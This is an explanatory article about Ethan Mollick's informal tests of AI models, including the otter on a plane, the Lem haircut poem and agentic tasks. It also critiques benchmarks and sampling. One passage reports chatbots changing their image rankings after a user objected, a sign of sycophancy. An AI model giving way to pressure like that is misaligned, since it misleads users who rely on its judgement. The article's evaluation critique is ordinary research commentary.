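# Ethan Mollick's informal tests of AI models, including the otter on a plane using wifi

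## Why Mollick tests AI models himself

Ethan Mollick is an associate professor of management at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, where he studies how AI affects work, teaching and starting companies. He also writes One Useful Thing, a newsletter about AI, where he tries new models on his own prompts and small projects. In the best known of these tests, he asks an image or video generator for an otter on a plane using wifi. In others, he asks for a poem, working software or an opinion on a business idea. The tests are informal. He gives a prompt to one or more models and judges the results himself by eye, without setting a scoring rule in advance.

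Wharton's faculty page also lists Mollick as co-director of its Generative AI Labs. In *Welcome to One Useful Thing*, he describes the newsletter as a "research-based view on the implications of AI" and says that he writes every post himself. His first book on the subject, *Co-Intelligence*, came out in early 2024 and became a bestseller. *Co-Existence* followed on 20 October 2026. His finances matter because he reviews commercial products. "I take no money from OpenAI or any other AI lab," he wrote in April 2026 at the end of *Sign of the future*, his review of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. He disclosed in the review's opening line that he had early access to the model. Early access is a weaker tie than a fee, but a lab can withhold it from a reviewer it dislikes.

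### Benchmarks and the jagged frontier

Most comparisons of AI models rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Companies use the scores to compare their new models with rivals'. Contamination can make these comparisons unreliable. If a model's training data includes the test or its answers, its score can rise without any improvement in ability. Saturation can also make them unreliable, because once the best models all pass a test easily, their scores no longer show which is better.

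Mollick gave an example of saturation in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, a post he published on the day *Co-Existence* came out. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. By Mollick's account that length doubled eight times after the release of GPT-4 and stood at 17 hours in April 2026. Then METR announced that its existing methods could no longer measure the best models accurately. (METR has since written harder tasks, and reported in November 2026 that public models reach up to 27 hours on them.)

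The other idea behind Mollick's testing is the jagged frontier, the uneven boundary of AI ability that leaves AI good at some hard tasks and bad at some that look easy. The phrase comes from an experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues ran with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom worked with GPT-4. On 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants with AI finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of over 40% higher quality. On a task the researchers chose to be beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct solution than consultants without AI.

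The boundary of what AI models can do is jagged, so a model may handle a hard problem and fail at an easier one. An average score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular job, and buyers can't rely on choosing the model with the highest score. Mollick writes on the site for *Co-Existence* that nobody can give readers a map of this boundary for their own work.

### What he thinks is wrong with benchmarks

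Mollick made his full argument for testing models himself in the November 2025 One Useful Thing essay *Giving your AI a Job Interview*. He first points out that many benchmarks and their answer keys are public, so they end up in training data, either by accident or because a developer wants a better score.

Even a clean test may not measure anything clear. Mollick's example is MMLU-Pro, a popular multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question. One question asks for the approximate mean cranial capacity of *Homo erectus*. Another asks which place appears in the title of a 1979 live album by the rock band Cheap Trick. Mollick says he has "no idea" what a correct answer shows about the model. His criticism is fair but minor. Artificial Analysis, in *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, describes MMLU-Pro as 12,000 graduate-level questions across 14 subject areas, and two odd questions cannot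 show that the rest are equally pointless.

Test scores are also hard to calibrate. Nobody knows whether moving from 84% to 85% is as hard as moving from 40% to 41%, so a one-point lead near the top could mean a great deal or almost nothing. Errors in the questions make this worse because they can put a perfect score out of reach. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 95%, and one that scored 99% would probably have seen the key.

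His last complaint is that the few benchmarks he considers robust deal with mathematics, science, reasoning and coding. There is very little to help someone compare models on writing, sociological analysis, business advice or empathy.

Mollick concedes that the benchmarks taken together "appear to measure some underlying ability factor". The better ones, among which he counts METR's, show the same upward trend as the rest, and so do tests of AI on real work in fields such as medicine and finance. He also uses benchmarks himself to chart progress in the October 2026 post, where he calls a set of very hard science questions his "old favorite".

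The concession considerably weakens the earlier complaints. Trivia questions, uneven scales and faulty answer keys add noise to a single score, but that noise should not make scores on dozens of unrelated tests rise together. Contamination could, since it raises scores on every public test, but it would not explain gains on tasks that no model had seen. Benchmark publishers have also found ways to reduce contamination. LiveCodeBench, for instance, continually collects new programming problems, and the legal software company Harvey keeps the 120 tasks in its legal benchmark private.

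Even a hundred sound tests of mathematics and coding can show that models are improving without showing which one a novelist or a sales director should use. That gap has narrowed since Mollick wrote. By late November 2026, the evaluations that Artificial Analysis listed included legal work, customer support, medical records and models' personality in conversation, but none scored fiction or poetry.

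### Vibes for individuals

Mollick recommends that people choosing a model for daily use go by what he calls vibes, the impression a frequent user forms of a model's strengths and habits. He says people who work with many models come to recognise differences they would struggle to describe. Some develop their own tests to reveal these differences. The programmer Simon Willison asks every model to draw a pelican on a bike, and Mollick has the otter and, by his count, dozens of others. Mollick looks for errors, answers that resemble every other model's, and recurring themes and biases, and a benchmark that marks answers right or wrong would miss most of these.

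Mollick openly acknowledges the method's weaknesses. A model gives a different answer each time, so comparing two models on one attempt each is unfair unless the tester is rigorous about it. Better prompts may also produce better results, so a poor result can be the tester's fault. Mollick considers the most important weakness to be that the method relies on feelings instead of real measures. He still thinks it is good enough for an individual, and the low stakes support that view, since a person who picks the wrong chatbot notices within a week or two and switches.

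### A job interview for organisations

For a company, one choice of model may shape thousands of decisions. Mollick asked several models to rate a dubious business idea ten times each and found that each model's ratings were fairly consistent but differed widely from those of other models. If a firm takes advice from a model that rates ideas generously, its decisions will repeatedly lean the same way, and no single answer will look wrong enough to raise concern.

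Mollick's essay compares choosing an AI model to hiring. Companies tend to buy AI as they buy software, looking for a product that is good enough at the right price. They do not choose senior staff that way, and they would not appoint a vice-president based on SAT scores. He wants companies to give models a job interview by writing realistic tasks from their own work, running each task several times on each model, and having experts compare the results. They would repeat this several times a year as new models arrive.

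His example of how to do it properly is GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in September 2025 with *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*. The test covers 44 occupations that people carry out mostly on a computer, from lawyers and nurses to film editors. They come from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product, which gives the test its name.

In the first stage of the test, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had produced, such as a legal brief or an engineering blueprint. Mollick says a task takes an expert four to seven hours. *GDPval*, the paper on the test by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, puts the average at seven hours, with some tasks taking weeks.

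In the second stage, the models attempted the tasks, and graders later compared their work with a human expert's. Mollick writes that other experts, paid by the hour, produced the human versions, but OpenAI says the people who wrote the tasks did.

Grading, the third stage, was the expensive part. Experts from the same occupation ranked two unlabeled pieces of work, which took over an hour per comparison on average. For the main results, Patwardhan and colleagues used a subset of 220 tasks, ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each attempt. Each model therefore required 1,980 comparisons, or roughly a working year of expert time. Few companies will pay for anything close to that. The blinding was also imperfect, because Claude's work was often written in the first person and Grok's occasionally included the name Grok.

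Even with this much care, the graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. If two professionals can spend an hour on the same pair of documents and disagree about which is better, one person's quick impression is weak evidence for choosing between two closely matched models.

The highest-scoring model in 2025 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the human expert's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, uses a stricter measure by default, counting only wins. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on following instructions. Mollick was more interested in the differences between occupations. The best models beat the humans at software development and personal financial advice, but lost clearly to pharmacists, industrial engineers and real estate agents. ChatGPT did better at sales management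 and Claude at financial advice. These results illustrate the jagged frontier, but the graded subset has only five tasks per occupation, too few to settle which model a sales department should use.

GDPval also supports Mollick's warning about prompts. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work and formatting, and gave it some extra technical help, its win rate rose by five percentage points. They acknowledge that the test is easier than real work in one respect. Each task comes with its full context and allows one attempt, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants and then revise.

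Scores on GDPval have since risen substantially. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported that the share of wins and ties was 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores call for some caution because OpenAI has published the 220 tasks, which leaves GDPval open to Mollick's complaint about public tests. OpenAI had also found in 2025 that further training could raise an experimental model's score. A company that keeps its interview questions private avoids this problem.

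As models outperform the human experts, comparing them with humans becomes less useful for distinguishing the best ones. Patwardhan and colleagues foresaw this and suggested replacing the human work with that of stronger models. Artificial Analysis now runs a version of GDPval that compares models with each other and converts the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full on 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, on 1856. The margins of error are about 25 points either way, and on the usual Elo scale a ten-point lead means winning about 51 comparisons in 100, so the three are practically level. A company choosing among them can't rely on the average and will have to look at its own tasks, much as Mollick advised.

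### The impossibility list

In *Gradually, then Suddenly*, a July 2024 essay, Mollick argued that technologies matter when they cross a threshold. Digital cameras sold to a niche until their pictures were about as good as a Polaroid's, then dominated the market within a couple of years. The thresholds are harder to see with AI. For the essay, Mollick wanted a graph of camera sales based on columns of figures in an old PDF. GPT-4 produced nonsense, much as it had in similar experiments earlier that year. The newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both made the graph almost perfectly, and he decided to give such work to AI from then on.

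Someone who sees AI fail at a task once and never tries again will miss any later improvement. Mollick suggests keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost do but can't do yet, and retrying them whenever a new model appears. His example at the time was creating a satisfying puzzle or mystery. Willison (2024) quoted the passage on his blog the same day.

The list avoids saturation because its owner replaces tasks that have become easy with harder ones, but it doesn't account for chance. Suppose an old model and its successor each manage a task three times in ten. A user who tries each model once has a 21% probability (0.7 × 0.3) of seeing the old one fail and the new one succeed, and will then cross the task off even though the new model is no better at it. Trying the task several times with each model would mostly prevent this mistake, though it takes some patience. Some tasks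 stay on the list however many times they are tried. In October 2026, after two and a half years of new models, Mollick still judged AI to be "quite a bad long-form writer".

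## One picture prompt repeated from 2023 to 2026

The Otter Test began on a flight, when Mollick was trying out a new image generator with his teenage daughter and the plane's wifi wasn't working. Otters were her favourite animal, so he typed "otter on a plane using wifi", and just then the connection came back. He posted a thread that went viral. He told the story in June 2025, in the One Useful Thing post *The recent history of AI in 32 otters*, and dated the flight to two years earlier. By then the prompt had become one of his regular tests of new image generators.

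The prompt is a better test than its origin suggests. Otters, aircraft cabins and laptops are each common in photographs but rarely appear together, so an image generator has to combine them. It also has to suggest wifi, which is invisible, usually by showing the otter looking at a laptop screen.

For each picture and video in the 2025 post, Mollick took the first four results and showed the best. When a reader complained in the comments on One Useful Thing that the pictures were dull, Mollick replied that he had used "the same basic prompt for each". The wording varied somewhat: the main Midjourney series uses the original six words, the videos add "on a computer", and some other pictures come from much longer requests. The fairest comparisons are therefore between pictures made with the same technique.

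Mollick probably made the earliest-dated otter pictures later than their labels suggest, using old software. He first typed the prompt in 2023, but he labels one Midjourney otter "the start of 2022" and another the end of that year. A reposted copy of his post also includes an otter labelled 2021, from an older generator called VQGAN+CLIP. Midjourney lets users choose past versions in its settings, and Weird Wonderful AI Art used that option to run the same prompts through successive versions. Willison (2023), in *Midjourney 5.1*, similarly compared two versions, using pelicans at a tea party.

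If Mollick made the early pictures later using old models, the label gives the age of the model rather than the picture. This shouldn't affect the comparison, since an old model given the prompt in 2025 should draw roughly what it would have drawn in 2022. But he would have chosen the early pictures after seeing the later ones, and he could have favored bad ones.

### What choosing the best of four does

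If a model draws an acceptable otter 30% of the time, four independent tries will all fail about 24% of the time (0.7⁴), so at least one will succeed about 76% of the time. Someone who sees only the picture chosen from those four could easily mistake an unreliable model for a reliable one.

Mollick applied the same best-of-four rule to every model, so the rule alone cannot create an upward trend, but it can hide part of one. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will produce at least one good otter in 34% of sets of four, compared with 97% for a model that succeeds 60% of the time and almost 100% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. If a model's success rate rises from 30% to 90%, a user's chance of getting a good picture on the first attempt triples, but the best of four was probably good even at 30%.

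Mollick describes diffusion models, the kind behind his early otter pictures, as "pretty random" and says they often need several tries. He thought the newest ones, such as Google's Imagen 4, were better in this respect. The typical otter picture may therefore have improved by more than the ones in his post suggest.

Choosing the best picture also favours erratic models. If the quality of a model's pictures follows a bell curve, the best of four will on average be about one standard deviation above the mean. Of two models with the same average, the one with the wider spread will therefore look better in the post, though it will give its users poor pictures more often.

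### Diffusion

A diffusion model starts with random static and turns it into a picture over dozens of steps. At each step it uses the prompt to predict what the noise should become and adjusts the whole image at once. Mollick compares this to sculpting a block of marble, whereas a language model writes a story one word after another. The same prompt gives such varied results because different static leads to a different picture.

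Midjourney's otter from the start of 2022 is a mass of what Mollick calls "melted fur". The otter from the end of that year is recognisable, but it has too many fingers and a strange keyboard. The 2023 otter is photorealistic, but the keyboard and the plane's windows are still wrong. Lighting and positioning improve in 2024, and Mollick calls the photorealism of the 2025 image excellent. Willison also dates Midjourney's photorealism to 2023, describing version 5, released that March, as the first to produce such images reliably.

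The pictures had convincing fur and light before they had correct fingers, keys and windows. A patch of fur can look convincing whatever surrounds it, but a hand needs the right number of fingers and a keyboard needs its keys in rows. These later corrections are better evidence of progress than the pictures' increased beauty, partly because two people would probably agree on whether a hand has too many fingers.

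Mollick also asked for the otter in the style of the Bayeux Tapestry, the painter Egon Schiele, street graffiti and Japanese woodblock prints. He finds this range of styles more interesting than the realism, and says it is central to the controversy over these models. Companies train many of them on pictures from the web, including copyrighted ones, so the models can imitate living artists who have not given permission or been paid.

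### Multimodal generation

Until spring 2025, chatbots usually produced pictures by writing a prompt and passing it to a separate diffusion model. A chatbot could interpret a request correctly and still have little control over the result. OpenAI and Google then released multimodal generators, in which the language model makes the picture itself. It adds small patches of colour one after another, much as it adds words to a sentence.

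Mollick tested this control with a harder request. He asked for an otter on an airplane using wifi, with image-generation software on its laptop screen creating a picture of an otter on a plane using wifi. He got it on his first attempt, without choosing among four images.

Mollick then admitted that his daughter's favourite animal was the sea otter and that every picture so far had shown a river otter. With a multimodal model, he could ask for a sea otter instead, and for a mohawk and a particular brand of gaming laptop. In practical work, the ability to change one detail of an existing picture matters more than a slightly better first draft, and the original prompt doesn't test that ability. Mollick said he now always used multimodal generators when he wanted a particular picture. He used Midjourney and Imagen for visual impact when he had time to sort through random results.

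### Drawing with code

Mollick wanted to know whether models understand what they draw or only recombine patterns from their training images. So he asked language models to draw the otter in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in academic papers.

A TikZ picture is a list of shapes and coordinates, and the model writes it without seeing the result. If the otter's head is a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 3), its ears belong near (−0.7, 3.7) and (0.7, 3.7), because those points lie on the circle's edge. The model has to work out the position of every ear, paw and window this way, and a mistake can leave an ear detached from the head.

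The idea came from a well-known paper on GPT-4 by Microsoft researchers. In Mollick's account, they treated a unicorn that GPT-4 drew with TikZ code as a possible "spark" of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Mollick had "a little less luck" when he asked GPT-4 for his otter. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in 2025, although it took "on a plane" literally and drew the otter sitting on the wing.

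Mollick argues that there is very little TikZ art to learn from, so a model cannot reproduce memorized code and must work out how to draw the picture. That is plausible for the otter, since probably few people have drawn one on a plane in TikZ. But the model may have learned from drawings in other graphics languages how to build a cartoon animal out of ovals. It would still have to fit the animal to a plane and a laptop, which takes some spatial reasoning.

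### Does the otter reveal a world model?

In November 2025, Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing that tests like the otter on a plane give a sense of an AI's understanding of how things relate to each other, which he called its "world model".

The failures support him to some extent. A model that draws a convincing paw with too many fingers has learned what paws look like without learning how they are put together. Successes are harder to interpret. Many photographs show people using laptops in plane seats, so a model could pass by replacing the person with an otter, without representing anything about planes or wifi.

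Changing the relationships between the objects would test the claim better. A tester could ask for an otter holding a plane, a laptop sitting on an otter, or three otters sharing one keyboard, and see whether the model kept drawing the familiar scene. Mollick's picture within a picture comes closest to this and is better evidence than any of the plain otter pictures, though it is a single run.

The test's popularity has also weakened it. Mollick has published dozens of these pictures with the prompt, and later models may have trained on them. This is less of a concern for the TikZ version, because fewer people have copied it.

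The prompt is also ambiguous. One reader pointed out that, read strictly, it describes a plane using wifi, with an otter on it, and asked why no model had drawn that. The models had evidently learned what people usually mean by such a phrase. Gemini's otter on the wing also fits the wording, and Mollick had no rule for deciding whether it passed.

A reader of Mollick's April 2026 review commented on One Useful Thing that the test shows what a system can produce but nothing about the gap between producing and understanding. The reader is right that a good picture does not show the gap has closed, but the claim is too strong, because repeated errors about the same relationship do reveal a gap.

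### Video, open models and fakes

In the 2025 post, video improves the fastest. Mollick used the same prompt to compare Runway's Gen-3 alpha, which he considered the best video generator of July 2024, with Google's Veo 3 less than a year later. Veo 3 also generated the sound.

He tried open-weight models alongside the commercial ones, and the results were uneven:

| Task | Open-weight model | Mollick's verdict in June 2025 |
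|---|---|---|
| Still picture | Flux, on his home computer | Remarkably close to the best closed models |
| TikZ drawing | DeepSeek r1 | Not quite as good as Gemini |
| Video | Tencent's HunyuanVideo, on his home computer | "Hideous", but catching up |
| Multimodal picture | None available | Likely to change soon |

He concluded from these results that open models are often only months behind. The still picture and the TikZ drawing fit that conclusion, but one ugly clip from HunyuanVideo is not enough to estimate how many months behind it was.

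Mollick concluded that pictures and videos would soon be good enough to fool most people, and that open models would make the technology very hard to regulate because anyone can download and modify them. He thought people should prepare for a world in which nobody can tell real images from generated ones. To show how near this was, he ended with a video made from simple prompts to Veo 3, including "like the musical Cats but for otters". He said going from melted fur to realistic video with sound took less than three years, but by his own labels it took slightly longer, since Midjourney started in March 2022.

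The otter images are indirect evidence of whether AI-generated pictures can fool people, because nobody will mistake an otter with a laptop for a news photograph, however realistic it looks. A researcher who wanted to know whether people can tell real pictures from generated ones would have to show them both kinds without labels and count their mistakes.

Mollick's method is well suited to assessing forgery, however, because the best result matters more there than the typical one. Publishing the best of four results exaggerates how reliable a model is for an ordinary user, but a forger also picks the best result and can make far more than four attempts. A model that produces a convincing fake only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of producing at least one in 20 tries.

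His point about regulation is also sound, because a government can order a company to change its service but cannot recall a model from thousands of home computers. One reader was less worried and remarked that people had managed without unfakable pictures of distant places until about a century ago. That is true, but courts and newspapers have since come to rely on photographs and would need a replacement.

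### Harder otters

By November 2025 Mollick was writing that otters on planes had "gotten too easy". The test no longer separated the best models. He gave OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 a stranger prompt, asking for 1960s documentary footage about a band's famous last concert before an incident with a swarm of otters. He called the result impressive. It had no plane, laptop or wifi, so nobody could compare it with the earlier otters.

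He then tried a more elaborate version on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and its image generator, Nano Banana Pro. He asked for a picture of otter scientists at a whiteboard explaining his test, which the model had to look up, and using a wall of photos of otters on planes using laptops to show that AI had passed it.

*What's Wrong with This Picture?*, from the newsletter Thinking Aides, describes giving the same prompt to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2, and compares the three images with Mollick's own. Gemini first returned a written description and produced an image only after a second request.

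Mollick's image was the most photorealistic of the four and, in the writer's view, the most misleading. The drawings on the whiteboard did not match their captions, and none showed an otter in an aircraft cabin. Some otters on the wall had phones or tablets instead of laptops, and one label read "Wi WiFi". Gemini's second image added test tubes and listed "environmental impact" as part of the test, a phrase apparently taken from a comment under the 2025 post. The GPT-5.2 image looked successful until the writer noticed that the otter on the whiteboard had two tails.

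GPT-5.1 Instant drew the plainest image, a cartoon that the writer first thought childish but still judged the only one that met the whole brief. When AI models compared the four images, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini preferred one of the two polished Gemini images, and only Claude chose the cartoon. The others changed their answers after the writer pointed out the flaws, but this is weak evidence that they recognized the flaws, since chatbots often give way when a user disagrees.

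The errors are specific enough to be persuasive, and they show a weakness in judging a crowded picture by eye, since a tester who glances at a whiteboard full of neat writing is likely to be impressed before reading it. The ranking of the models is much less secure. Like Mollick, the newsletter relied on one judge, and each entry was a single image. Gemini's two attempts differed considerably, so another run might have changed the order. Even the choice of winner is open to dispute, because the prompt said the model must search for Mollick's test, and the writer says Gemini did so for both its images but never says whether GPT-5.1 did.

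### "The Otter Test has fallen"

In April 2026 Mollick asked OpenAI's new image generator for a photo of an otter scientist presenting the test's results, then for the first page of an academic paper about the test. He also asked for a gallery of otters on airplanes in the styles of eight painters, from Titian to Rothko, with a readable label under each. He said all this would have been impossible a few months earlier. That was an exaggeration in the case of the otter scientist, since Google's generator had already made a similar scene with mostly correct text. He argued more convincingly that a model that can place readable text in a detailed picture can also make slides and product mock-ups.

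In October 2026 Mollick announced that "The Otter Test has fallen". He showed a picture made 30 months earlier by Midjourney, in his view the best image generator of the time, and then turned to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, an unusual choice because Claude is a language model, not an image generator. Mollick (2026) had written in *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, a June review of another Claude model, that Claude "cannot generate images" and had made all the art for a set of games with mathematics alone. If Opus 5.5 had the same limitation, its otter was closer in method to the TikZ otters than to Midjourney's.

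It is hard to say when a model first passed the test, because Mollick never specified what a pass required. Midjourney drew a photorealistic otter in 2023 and an excellent one in 2025. Mollick called the test too easy that November, and he described it as already passed in his whiteboard prompt. Each of these dates is defensible. With a rule such as "nine out of ten pictures show an otter with a normal keyboard in a normal cabin", he could have named the first model to succeed, and other people could have checked.

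Repeated trials would still be useful now that the best results are so good. In autumn 2026 Karo, MacLellan and colleagues (2026), in *30 Creators Tested What Claude Opus 5.5 Can Do...*, had newsletter writers ask Opus 5.5 for a promotional video, changing only the name and web address in a shared prompt. The 21 who scored their own results gave scores across the full range from 0 to 10, with a median of 6. Some of the spread came from differences in taste, and some from saved instructions and brand information that some writers had already given Claude. Six of the 21 gave their video 8 or more and another six gave theirs 3 or less, so a reader of only one review could have formed almost any opinion of the model.

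## Writing, coding and work tasks

Mollick has also reused several written prompts over the years. The one with the strictest rules is his Lem test, named after the Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem. In a story from Lem's *The Cyberiad* (1965), the inventor Trurl builds a machine that writes poetry, and his rival Klapaucius tries to defeat it with an impossible order for six cleverly rhymed lines about a haircut, "lofty, noble, tragic, timeless", in which every word begins with s. Lem's English translator, Michael Kandel, invented this challenge. The Polish original asks for a different poem, in words beginning with c. Kandel's poem retells the story of Samson and opens "Seduced, shaggy Samson snored."

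Anyone can check the first letters and count the lines. Rhyme is more debatable, since Kandel himself pairs "snored" with "shorn", and whether a poem is noble or tragic is a matter of taste.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern tried Lem's poetry prompts on GPT-3 in 2020. Mollick later quoted some of the results, including the phrase "Scissorman swindler, sophister", and said they neither followed the rules nor made sense. On 16 February 2023, posting as emollick (2023), he shared attempts by GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. One person replied that all three had used words that don't start with s. Another told him to ask ten more times, because every answer would be different.

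On 22 March, emollick reported that Google's Bard had failed too. A reader replied that Bing failed every time in all three of its settings, and passed only when told to research poetry first. If so, the result depended more on the instructions than on luck.

In February 2023 Mollick wrote that, besides using difficult poems from *The Cyberiad*, he had spent a year asking every AI to write a sestina. A sestina has six stanzas whose lines end with the same six words in a changing order, and a short closing stanza that uses all six. Bing came close, but added a stanza and botched the ending. ChatGPT lost track of the end words sooner, replacing "life" with "strife".

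The blog post *Trurl's Electronic Bard vs. ChatGPT* (2023) prints the whole poem ChatGPT wrote from the haircut prompt in March 2023. The poem has six rhyming lines and tells a coherent story about a bad haircut, but 22 of its 38 words don't start with s. In the GPT-3 lines Mollick quoted, most words start with s, but they don't make sense.

Mollick reported in One Useful Thing's *Change blindness* that by 2024 Claude 3.5 was the only model that had done both, though he thought its poem less clever than Kandel's. A reader who tried the challenge without AI kept to the letter s but wrote seven lines.

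In June 2026 Mollick reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable had written a ten-page rhyming epic about a haircut, with every word starting with s. A single success at this length is more informative than one in a short poem. A model that picks a permitted word 99% of the time would get through a 38-word poem without a mistake about 68% of the time, but would almost never get through a 2,000-word poem. Even at 99.9%, it would finish the longer poem without a mistake only about 14% of the time. A model that can run code could also search its draft for forbidden words and replace them, which is a useful but different skill, and neither skill ensures that the poem is good.

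### The starship and the 47 words

Mollick also regularly asks models for JavaScript code for "the control panel of a starship in the distant future". Nobody knows what such a panel should look like, so the only clear failure is code that doesn't run. The prompt is more useful for comparing style, because a tester who has seen a dozen of these panels will notice when a new model's design is like the others.

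In November 2025, on One Useful Thing, Mollick compared four models on a writing prompt that includes arithmetic. It asks for a paragraph about a person who has been rationing words since learning they had only ten thousand left in their life, and who now has 47 left and is holding their newborn. If the character says five words, 42 should remain, so a reader can catch a mistake by subtracting.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Mollick considered the weakest of the four, lost count of the words. GPT-5 Thinking counted correctly, though he doubted that anyone would use up all 47 words. He also found that its fiction tended to use complex metaphors at the expense of the story. Kimi K2 Thinking produced some interesting phrases, but its plot didn't quite make sense. He said Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed why people often regard it as a strong writer.

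Two readers checking Gemini's counting would reach the same answer, but they might well disagree about GPT-5's metaphors. Mollick also knew which model had written each paragraph, and he told readers that the results would not surprise regular users. A judge who expects Claude to write well may rate its paragraph more favorably.

### Larger coding tasks

For his April 2026 review on One Useful Thing, Mollick asked several models to build a 3D simulation of a harbour town from 3000 BCE to 3000 AD. It had to look beautiful, give him some control, and be "procedurally generated", meaning that code would create the town from rules. The models included OpenAI's o3, which was then a year old, Kimi K2.6, which he called the best open-weight model, and the new GPT-5.5 Pro.

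Only GPT-5.5 Pro modelled a town that evolved, while the others replaced old buildings with new ones as the centuries passed. This observation is more useful than a verdict on beauty because it concerns how the program works, and readers could check it in the online gallery where Mollick put every result. GPT-5.5 Pro finished in 20 minutes, compared with 33 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Each model ran only once, so some of that difference could come from how busy OpenAI's computers were.

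In June he described a much bigger task, making an isochrone map, which shows how far a traveller can get from a place in a given time. Mollick dates the first such map, of journeys from London, to 1881. He had tried the task on many earlier models without getting even a "halfway useful" result. He asked Fable for a well-researched, attractive map covering several cities, with real data on flights, trains, driving, walking and travel to and from the airport. Fable suggested imitating the 1881 design, and he agreed.

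Fable then worked for several hours. It started other AI models to look up travel times while it wrote the code. Mollick believed these were mostly the cheaper Claude Sonnet. They gathered data on over 2,200 flights, rail timetables for countries from France to Japan, and road speeds by country from academic papers.

The map worked, but Mollick noticed that Fable had only estimated the times for many remote places, such as Greenland, so he told it to find the actual times. Fable assigned the research to groups of agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, and had them test one another's results. They found out how often ships sail to Pitcairn Island in the Pacific and how to reach Grise Fiord, in the Canadian Arctic, from Ottawa. Mollick made a few more requests, including one for other ways to display the data.

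Mollick was impressed, but uneasy about how little he had done. Fable had made hundreds of small decisions that he neither saw nor understood, and he called AI used this way "the ultimate black box". He caught the Greenland problem because the map showed estimates where he expected exact figures. A wrong number that looked exact would be harder to spot. Someone without expertise could estimate how common such errors are by looking up fifty journeys chosen at random.

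A later project handled missing information better. In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) described asking Fable 5.1 to reconstruct the novelist Umberto Eco's library in 3D. Fable could not find a floor plan, so it worked from videos, photographs and two catalogues. It placed about 5,000 books among 27,000 shelf slots and marked each one as certain, a guess or unknown. It also drew the bookcases in fog where no camera had reached, so visitors can see how much of the library is guesswork.

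### The crowdfunding papers

Mollick argues in the same essay that only experts can see the pattern of AI's successes and failures in their own field. His field is entrepreneurship, and much of his earlier research was on crowdfunding. He still has hundreds of data files from that research that he never turned into a paper. They make good test material because no model can have memorised the finished article.

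Mollick first described giving a model files of this kind in November 2025, in One Useful Thing's *Three Years from GPT-3 to Gemini 3*. Gemini 3 recovered the data, including some corrupted files. He then asked it for an original paper on an important theoretical topic in entrepreneurship or business strategy, without suggesting a topic. It produced a 14-page paper after a couple of vague follow-ups such as "make it better".

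Mollick particularly liked a measure Gemini devised for how unusual a crowdfunding project was, based on comparing its description with those of the other projects. But some of the statistics needed more work, and some of the theorising went beyond the evidence. The paper improved greatly when he gave the kind of loose guidance he would give a student.

*Gemini 3 Pro Is Here?!*, a post from the newsletter Thinking Aides, points out a problem on the first page of Gemini 3's paper. The title includes the phrase "Distinctiveness Trade-off", but according to the abstract, data from more than 30,000 Kickstarter campaigns show that distinctiveness is not a trade-off. This is clumsy but not fatal, since a title can name an idea that the paper rejects. The writer also asks why Mollick had not given the same files to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a more serious criticism. Without that comparison, readers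 can see what Gemini 3 can do but can't tell how much of it is new.

In April 2026 Mollick reused his crowdfunding files to test GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's app for programming and other computer work. He asked it to sort out the data, come up with a new hypothesis, test it and write an academic paper with a literature review. He then had GPT-5.5 Pro comment on the draft and passed the comments back. He used four prompts in all and did not edit the text himself.

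The literature and statistics in the paper were real. Mollick objected that the hypothesis was "not that interesting" and that the usual doubts about cause and effect remained, despite sophisticated methods. He would have been very happy with the paper as a second-year PhD project.

One reader overstated the result by commenting that AI could now replicate a Wharton credential in an afternoon. A second-year project is only one step towards a doctorate, and Mollick had spent years collecting the data. He also judged that the hypothesis was dull, which a reader outside the field would probably have missed because of the advanced statistics.

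### Fable 5.2 as a general expert

In November 2026 Mollick gave Claude Fable 5.2 a range of tasks to see whether it was artificial general intelligence. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines this as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick concluded that the model "almost" met this definition.

One task was to turn a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. As far as Mollick could tell, nobody had published instructions. Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six games for it, which worked on the first try without any feedback from him. This is one of the easiest results to judge, since a game that doesn't respond to the keys has failed.

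In a more open task, Mollick told Fable to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month, or at least $5,000 an hour. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter called Prebid Brief, which would tell equipment salespeople about park and water projects before local governments invited bids. It produced the first issues from the public agendas of 201 cities and counties, wrote a marketing plan and set prices.

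Then it asked permission to send public-records requests to local governments. Mollick stopped it and asked for a demonstration version instead, because he worried that the business would sell customers something poor.

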